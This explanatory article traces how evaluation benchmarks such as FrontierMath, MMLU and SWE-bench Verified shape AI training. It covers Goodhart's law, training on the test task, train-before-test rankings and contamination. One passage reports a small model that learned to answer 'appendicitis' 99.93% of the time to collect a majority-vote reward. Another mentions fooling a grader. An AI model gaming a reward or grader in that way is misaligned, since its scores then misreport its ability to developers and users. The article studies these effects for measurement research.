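# How evaluation benchmarks shape the training and behaviour of AI models

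## What is a benchmark, and how does a score reach a model's training?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming problems, puzzles or whole conversations. Developers publish the scores when they launch a model, customers and investors read them, and engineers build the next model with those scores in mind. A benchmark can therefore shape the models it was meant to measure, including by giving them habits that nobody intended to teach.

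In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe the simplest benchmarks as having four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

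Tests of language models have several parts besides the tasks. The held-out test set contains questions that the organisers keep out of the model's training data. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether an answer counts as right. The harness is everything around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, time limits and the code that passes messages back and forth. A leaderboard ranks the models publicly by score or user votes.

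### One question, from prompt to score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. Its hardest level is Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, and each problem condenses weeks of research into one question with a checkable answer, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

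Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the exact procedure. The harness sends the model a problem and a page of rules. The model may reason at length and run Python code, but each run is limited to thirty seconds and keeps nothing from earlier runs. The model can read and write a total of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and once it has used 660,000, the harness forces it to submit in its next message. The submission is a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer scores 0.

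Models are also prompted to explain their answers, but the explanation isn't scored, so a lucky guess scores as much as a proof. When Tier 4 opened, AI models had collectively solved three of its problems, and henry reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public, and the headline score comes from the 41 private ones, so each of those is worth about 2.4 percentage points. The privacy is only partial, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in an earlier version, along with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch did not find the difference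 statistically significant, and a leak would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

Grading can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its own grading program, re-graded old answers, and credited five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with a correct solution. A second fault was in the wording of a problem.

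The harness can matter more than either. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in a harness where it kept only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 99.9% in one that preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had seen the same effect two months earlier, when similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). News coverage mostly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those figures came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had published the comparison too.

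A score is an average over particular questions under particular conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when it also estimates how the model would do on an endless supply of similar questions. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. A sample of 41 is small enough that a model that would solve half of all such problems in the long run could easily score anywhere between 35% and 65%. There is also the separate question of whether the problems measure "mathematical ability" at all, which psychologists call construct validity.

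### The routes from a score to a model

Training a language model starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model has wide knowledge but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers or reward the answers they prefer, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and decline some requests.

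In one form of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a task and an automatic check picks out the successful ones. The check might be a unit test (a small program that tries out a piece of code) or a comparison with the known answer to a sum. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. These tasks look almost exactly like benchmark questions. FrontierMath's procedure, in which the model submits a function and receives a score of 1 or 0, could serve as a training reward without any change.

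Even so, a benchmark score usually affects a model through the decisions developers make. To choose training data, they train small models on different mixtures of text and keep the mixture whose model scores best. They also test several trial versions of a model and continue with the one that scores best. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, gives an example from image recognition in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Designers of neural networks often tried out candidates on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs, trucks and ships, and then scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet, a much larger collection. The test can determine which design developers keep even if no network trains on the test questions.

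Rewards let a benchmark influence training more directly. A developer who knows what a benchmark tests can write thousands of similar tasks and reward the model for succeeding at them. Researchers call this training on the test task.

Scores also affect whether a developer releases a model, since a version that trails its rivals on the usual tests may go back for more work. High scores bring in money and users too. Hardt observes that chief executives tell shareholders how well their company's model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions at college level. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states near its top that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". Buyers who respond to such figures pay for the next round of training, and developers learn which figures attract them.

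### Goodhart's law

Each of these routes puts pressure on a measurement. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this wording and notes how far the law's use has since spread. People now usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

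For a benchmark, it helps to split the score in two:

score = the ability wanted + everything else that raises the score

"Everything else" includes luck with the particular questions, familiarity with the format, a harness that happens to suit the model, leaked answers and mistakes the grader misses. Choosing the candidate with the highest total selects for both parts, because a candidate with a large second part is more likely to have the highest total.

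How much of a lead belongs to each part depends on how much each varies among the candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which the second part is independent noise. Write *A* for ability, *R* for the rest and *S* for their sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid S=s] \approx \mathbb{E}[A] + \left(s-\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[R]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

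Suppose a developer has many trial versions with an average ability of 50, and the rest averages zero. One version scores 70. If ability and the rest have equal variance, the best guess is that the version's true ability is 60 and the other 10 points come from the rest. If the variance of ability is four times as large as that of the rest, the best guess is 66. When the top models on a leaderboard are close in ability, Var(*A*) among them is small, and most of the gap between first and fifth place may come from the rest.

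No one has cheated in this example. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect "regressional" and argue that every measure has it, because every measure is inexact. The problem gets worse when people try to change the measure as well as select by it. In their example, a teacher drills pupils in test-taking. Scores may rise, but two tests that used to agree now agree less. A teacher who alters the grades changes the score without changing what the pupils have learned.

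Despite Goodhart's law, a higher score in the simple case above still means higher expected ability, though the gain is smaller than it appears. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that for normally distributed quantities, under fairly mild conditions, the real goal keeps rising without limit as the measure rises, even while the correlation between them falls to zero (the "benign" case). Models can therefore keep improving while the test gets worse at telling them apart. Much depends on how large the gap between measure and goal can be. If the gap follows a power law, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, so that raising the measure further does harm. A way to fool the grader on every question creates a huge gap, whereas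 familiarity with a question format probably creates a small one.

### How shared tests came to steer the field

Freiesleben and Zezulka write that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers. Few followed his example, and AI researchers of the time mostly judged one another's work as other scientists do, through peer review and argument. They also promised much more than they achieved. In 1966, for example, Minsky and Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a good part of a visual system.

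Their main American funder, the defence research agency DARPA, eventually wanted to know what its funding was achieving. In the late 1980s it adopted the "common task framework", which gave contestants a concrete problem and public training data, then scored them on data they had not seen. According to *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), speech recognition was among the first subjects, and TIMIT, a speech collection, is one of the oldest benchmark datasets.

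Accounts differ on whether these tests helped cause an early slump in AI or were a response to it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark, and that this helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) write that the slump came first and the government introduced benchmarks in response. Their history, which draws on interviews and archives, attributes the later shift from hand-written rules to statistical methods to funders' demand for measurable progress.

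Universities took up the practice when David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, as Hardt and Benjamin Recht recount in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entrants by a wide margin, and many researchers who had looked down on such networks changed their minds. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks like ImageNet, these networks might have taken many more years to gain acceptance. GLUE, released in 2018, tested language models on a set of reading and inference tasks. Models did so well on it so quickly that a harder version, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. MMLU came out in 2020.

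Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep a test set hidden and use it sparingly, because its scores soon become meaningless if they repeatedly use past results to choose new designs. Machine learning researchers did exactly that with test sets they had put on the internet, yet the field advanced. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt explains that competition needs only a sound *ranking*, and that rankings proved more reliable than scores. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. When researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web pictures, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the accuracies changed but the order stayed the same.

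That evidence is good, but it concerns image classifiers that all learned from the same training data. Hardt doubts that it carries over to language models. They train on different and largely undisclosed text, so a worse model may score higher just because its training prepared it more for the test. Many current rankings also average over dozens of tasks, and adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

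Other critics object to letting benchmarks steer research. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that ideas should be the unit of value in machine-learning research, cites studies in which the winning method depended on the choice of test set, and in which chance variation between training runs was much larger than the reported gain. This need not contradict Hardt, since large differences between designs may carry over from test to test even if small ones between close rivals do not. Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking gave the field its fastest progress, but say it did so by measuring little besides predictive accuracy. In their view, this left explainability and energy use unmeasured and crowded out approaches other than ever-larger neural networks. Both the credit and the blame involve some guesswork, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without benchmarks.

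### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark can now go from nearly impossible to nearly useless in little more than a year. Epoch launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, and once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
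| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

Part of the jump in the middle came from corrections to the test. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections to FrontierMath as a whole raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly unchanged, much as Hardt would expect.

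The rest was progress in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% by solving 40 of the 41 private problems, and it solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who set that problem, told Epoch's readers that AI models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated. A test is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. With only one problem left to solve, the next model can hardly show that it is better. Developers and testers then need a new target, and Epoch had one ready. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it can no longer score with a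 lucky guess. In September, Astra solved 2 of the 68.

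## How do developers train for a test without seeing its questions?

Developers can raise a model's score on a test without showing the model any of the test's questions. They can learn the types of questions, the required answer format and what the grader accepts from published examples, and give the model practice at all of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) coined the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and define it broadly as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training.

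Researchers agree that test questions should never appear in training data, but they have no such agreement about preparing a model for a test in other ways. Teaching a pretrained model to answer questions is a large part of making it useful, and a ban would be hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely find out what a model trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not call such preparation malpractice. They compare it with altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, which made them hard to compare with those who had not. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and athletes eventually came to consider it an excellent way to train.

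### Choosing what a model reads

The simplest method is to mix questions and answers into the pretraining text. From late 2023, developers began to mention this openly in technical reports. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta used a less direct method, choosing the text mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 based on benchmark scores.

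Choosing text by score is slow because each trial requires training a model. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple tested a faster method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which looks for web pages that resemble benchmark questions. It converts about 10 million sampled pages and more than 14,000 benchmark examples into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A page scores well if it is among the closest matches to at least one example. The researchers then train a small program to recognise high-scoring pages, use it to rank the whole collection of billions of documents, and keep the top tenth.

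Researchers trained more than 500 models to compare BETR, which uses benchmark examples to select training text, with other selection methods. Models trained on BETR's selection reached the same average score as models trained on the best existing selections with 35% to 55% of the computation. Leaked test questions did not explain the gain. The examples came from the benchmarks' training portions, and using test questions instead changed the average score only from 62.3 to 62.4.

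The choice of target had a large effect on what the models could do. A model whose text resembled HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, got 28.7% on MMLU, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. The same design trained on text resembling MMLU got 53.0%. Aiming at all ten standard tests together avoided such extremes, but still had a cost elsewhere:

| Pretraining text chosen for its likeness to | Average on the ten standard tests | Average on 39 other tests |
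|---|---|---|
| The ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Instruction data and a question-answering forum (DCLM-Baseline) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The researchers describe the first row as an example of Goodhart's law. The second row is more encouraging, because models trained on text chosen for the 39 other tests also did slightly better on ten tests that nobody had targeted than models trained on DCLM-Baseline. This benefit depended on variety, with no steady improvement on the untargeted tests until the researchers targeted more than five others.

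DCLM-Baseline is less neutral than it looks, because its developers chose their definition of "high-quality" text by trying out candidate examples and testing the resulting models on benchmarks. Much ordinary data selection is therefore a slower, less deliberate version of BETR. The effect may be weaker for larger models, which did best with much looser filtering. The best share of text to keep rose from about 3% for small training runs to a projected 30% for runs a thousand times larger.

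### Practice tasks for sale

In reinforcement learning, developers need tasks with automatic graders more than they need text. They train the model in "environments", software in which it can act, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at the companies that build these environments and the laboratories that use them. In one common type, the model must fix a bug in a software project, and the grader checks whether the project's unit tests now pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted programming benchmark, works the same way. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best people to write training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

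Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. Barber and Denain cite press reports that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. The Information reports that one seller, Fleet, went from $1 million in annualised revenue late one year to more than $60 million the next. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes how other companies in the trade hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering to produce the material.

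This stage of training can account for most of a model's progress. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and reinforcement learning alone.

It is harder to establish how much of the practice imitates known tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* in December 2025 that teams at the laboratories "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks. He argued that benchmarks are susceptible to this because a program can check the answers to nearly all of them, and he called training on the test set "a new art form". Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, gave Patel a milder account in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said developers want the scores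 to look good at launch, so they "take inspiration from the evals" when they decide what models should practise, probably without meaning to.

Both men know the work well, but both had left OpenAI by then, and Sutskever was partly repeating what he had heard. The market also provides some evidence against their claims. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing fastest for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, because buyers want tasks that are valuable as well as measurable. One founder said mathematics tasks were easy to make but did less to improve other abilities. Laboratories are evidently paying for more than benchmark scores, though nobody has published figures on how they divide their spending.

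### Giving every model the same practice

If developers won't say how much they trained their models for a test, an evaluator can still give all the models the same training for it and see whether the ranking changes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models (models that have had pretraining but no post-training) on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention question-and-answer data in pretraining.

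Newer models often train on more text, so a fair comparison has to allow for computation. A common estimate is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token of text. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about as much computation as Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters but trained on only 2 trillion tokens. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

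$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

*A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is its pretraining computation and *r* is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until computation passes the threshold *c*ₑ, then rises with the logarithm of computation at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and *ε* is noise. The main quantity is *θ*, the lead that newer models have over older ones that used the same computation. Its estimated value is about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

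Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models, training them a little further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance made double-digit gains. Afterwards *θ* was small on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

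Release date is an imperfect measure of practice, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. To check the explanation, the researchers gave a copy of each older model the same kind of practice and compared the copies with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Giving both the copies and the originals a further round of practice removed the lead. Practice can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between newer and older models, although this doesn't prove that it caused that gap.

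Changing the question format gave better evidence of what the newer models had learned. The usual scoring program for HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzle games) doesn't show the model a list of options. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and picks the most probable one. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with four lettered options, the newer models moved ahead by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. When the lettered options were removed from MMLU, the newer models' lead there shrank and was no longer significant.

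Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats. Small models are often bad at picking a letter (many have a strong habit of choosing A), and the newer models seem to have been better at this without knowing much more. Someone reading the MMLU leaderboard at the time would have mistaken this for a gain in knowledge.

The adjustment also changed models' rankings on GSM8K, by 7.7 places on average and by 21 for one model. Qwen 1.5 had looked far better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family whose training text probably contained few test-like questions. After equal practice, all three scored about as well as expected from the computation used to train them. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computation shrank to a sixth of its original size.

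Practice also affected emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. Older models needed about 10²² operations of pretraining before they did better than guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, and scores rose much more smoothly with computation. Some of the sudden improvement had come from models learning to answer in the required form.

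All of these models date from June 2024 or earlier, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Both tests have long been too easy for top models. The result is good evidence of how leaderboards misled people at the time, but weaker evidence about current leaderboards.

### Rankings that agree

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to the wider problem that different tests rank the same models differently. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first without fine-tuning and then after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training questions. This method, called train-before-test, required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

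They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two tests ranked about 76 of every 100 model pairs in the same order before the practice and 88 after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks started at only 0.55, and they finished at 0.84.

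Practice on a test's own training questions might have created a new ranking of the models. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have been trained on. For base models, this measure before any practice agreed well with the test rankings after practice (*τ* = 0.78), so the practice had apparently revealed differences that already existed. After practice, a single underlying factor, which rises with pretraining computation, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Much of what looks like a model's special talent may therefore be a difference in preparation, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters on mostly multiple-choice tests.

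*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, compares ordinary testing to an exam that students sit without shared preparation, so that some happen to have covered the material. Giving models the same preparation takes a lot of computation. In the earlier study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on high-end chips, while all the testing took 400. It also requires suitable practice questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide.

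### The same check on reasoning models

None of this covered models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through mathematics step by step, an area where developers have since reported some of their largest gains. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to give such models equal practice without a training set. In the first stage, a model repeatedly attempts one question with a known answer and learns the expected form. In the second, it answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training algorithm rewards the most frequent answer without showing the model the answer key.

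They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and to variants that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The variants' published scores were on average 27.07 points higher than the base model's. After every model had gone through both stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters followed the same pattern. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the published scores were 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. After equal practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, and the gap fell from 49.4 points to 5.8.

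Some of the shrinkage may come from how the scores were measured. The "before" figures come from other groups' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the "after" figures themselves, with their own prompts and a limit on answer length. The trained Llama version's "after" score was even almost 4 points lower than its "before" score. Differences in test setup could explain a few points, but hardly a base model's rise from 0.6% to 40.5%.

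Training a model on the test's own questions also looks suspicious, even without the answers. Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, trained models on one half without the answers, and tested them on the other. The models scored almost the same on both halves, so they had learned something general about the task.

Some variants, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, stayed ahead of the base model after equal practice. They were trained by distillation, which means learning from another model's outputs, in this case solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model already produces occasionally, whereas a stronger model's solutions can contain steps the weaker one would never have tried.

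Unfamiliarity can also make models look worse than they are. On a benchmark where models diagnose real hospital cases from patient records, the small model Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing. Practice raised its score to 42.3% and brought two Qwen3 models close to the score of human doctors. The stage with one answered question was essential here. Without it, another small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers always earn the reward.

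### Familiarity or useful skill?

In these experiments, practice may have taught the models only the test's format, in which case their higher scores are weak evidence of ability, or it may have taught them something useful that the scores should reflect. Equal scores after equal practice do not show which happened, because a few hours of training might remove a superficial handicap or teach the weaker model a real skill.

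For MMLU, the first reading is better supported, because the newer models' advantage appeared only when the same questions had lettered options. The GSM8K result is less clear. Models practised on 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, which could well have taught them arithmetic, and the researchers had no comparison between formats to separate the two effects. In Wang and Heckel's experiment, the practice included only one answered question, so it can hardly have taught much mathematics. The base models must already have been able to solve many of the problems, but rarely did so when asked.

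That last difference matters a lot to someone who wants to use a model, though, because a base model that solves 0.6% of problems on request is of no use to a person who cannot train it, whatever its potential. Zhang therefore recommends ordinary leaderboards to people who want a model that works immediately, and train-before-test rankings to those who plan to adapt one. Developers choosing which trial version to continue with are in the second group, and an ordinary benchmark score can lead them to keep a version that was merely better prepared for the test.

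Whether the practice is useful also depends on how broad it is. Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and he thought current models resemble the first. The Apple experiments also suggest, on a small scale, that broader practice is more useful, since training on text aimed at a single test produced a specialised model, while training on text aimed at 39 tests improved results on ten others.

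Familiarity cannot fully explain the results of frontier models. GPT-6 Astra solved two open Erdős problems with proofs that nobody had found before, and knowing the format of a Lean proof is not enough to produce one. Familiarity may still explain part of the gap between two models on an ordinary leaderboard, where the checks for it are hardest to run. Majority voting doesn't suit programming, one of the subjects in which laboratories buy the most practice, because two correct programs may look nothing alike. Train-before-test requires permission to fine-tune the model, which some commercial developers do not readily give.

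## How do test questions get into training data, and how much do they raise scores?

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Remembering an answer may help with only one question, whereas practising on similar problems at least teaches the model a method. Contamination is hard to avoid because many test questions were on the web long before anyone put them in a test.

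SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia. SWE-bench, a programming test, takes its problems from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public. A developer who deletes every copy of these benchmarks from the training data still leaves the original passages and fixes in it. More copies appear after a test comes out, as researchers print sample questions in papers, programmers upload the dataset with their code, and websites turn exam questions into quizzes. Translations and paraphrases also spread the same content in different words.

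### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to look for the test's wording in the training data. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of text, mostly web pages, and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted how many appeared in the text. They called a question "clean" if less than 20% of its pieces appeared and "dirty" if at least 80% did.

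Twelve of the benchmarks had noticeable contamination. SQuAD was among the worst, at up to 40%. For reading tests like SQuAD, however, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage and not the question, so a match may only mean that the text included a Wikipedia article. For most other tests they searched for the question, and the large majority of matching questions appeared with the correct answer.

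This method misses translations and thorough paraphrases, which share few 50-character pieces with the original. It also requires access to the training data, which most developers keep secret. Public web crawls are only a rough substitute, because developers filter them heavily and add text from elsewhere.

Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file of a test. Developers can then discard any page that contains the code. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the code, and a correct completion is strong evidence that the model was trained on such a page. But someone who pastes one question into a forum will probably leave out the code, and the Wikipedia articles used to make SQuAD never had one.

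### Testing the model's memory

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can check it for test questions by asking the model to recite them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, and the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8% of cases. On a newer mathematics test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions.

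Some groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. When researchers repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The random rewards had probably made the models better at recalling MATH-500 answers they had already memorized.

This also makes Wang and Heckel's experiments harder to interpret. The same Qwen model scored similarly on the practised and unpractised halves of MATH-500, but it might have done so because it had already memorised the whole test. However, their smaller Llama model also gained a lot from practice, and the Llama result on recall suggests that memorisation does not fully explain the results.

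Whether a model can reproduce a test answer is not a reliable sign of whether it saw that answer in training, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*. A model may work out the standard answer from a detailed question without having seen the answer before. It may also remember the idea behind a solution and write it differently, so that a comparison of the wording finds no match.

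Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can reveal contamination even if the model doesn't recite the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, had people write GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty and style. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the drop was small for many leading models. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, although the relationship was loose.

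A drop like this is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure for anything more complicated than school arithmetic. New questions also don't remove the benefit of training on the test task, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do better on both sets.

### What SWE-bench Verified asks for

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 whose scores nearly every leading developer used to quote. It tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem starts with an issue (a report of a fault or missing feature) posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Someone has already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, which programmers use to build websites.

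The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and writes its own change. The harness then runs tests that failed on the old code, to check that the change fixes the issue, and tests that already passed, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model cannot see the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

The original SWE-bench contained many unfair problems, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for almost every major model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

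OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that February. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
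|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that the description does not give | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description, so a model that repairs the fault with a differently named function fails before the tests begin. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

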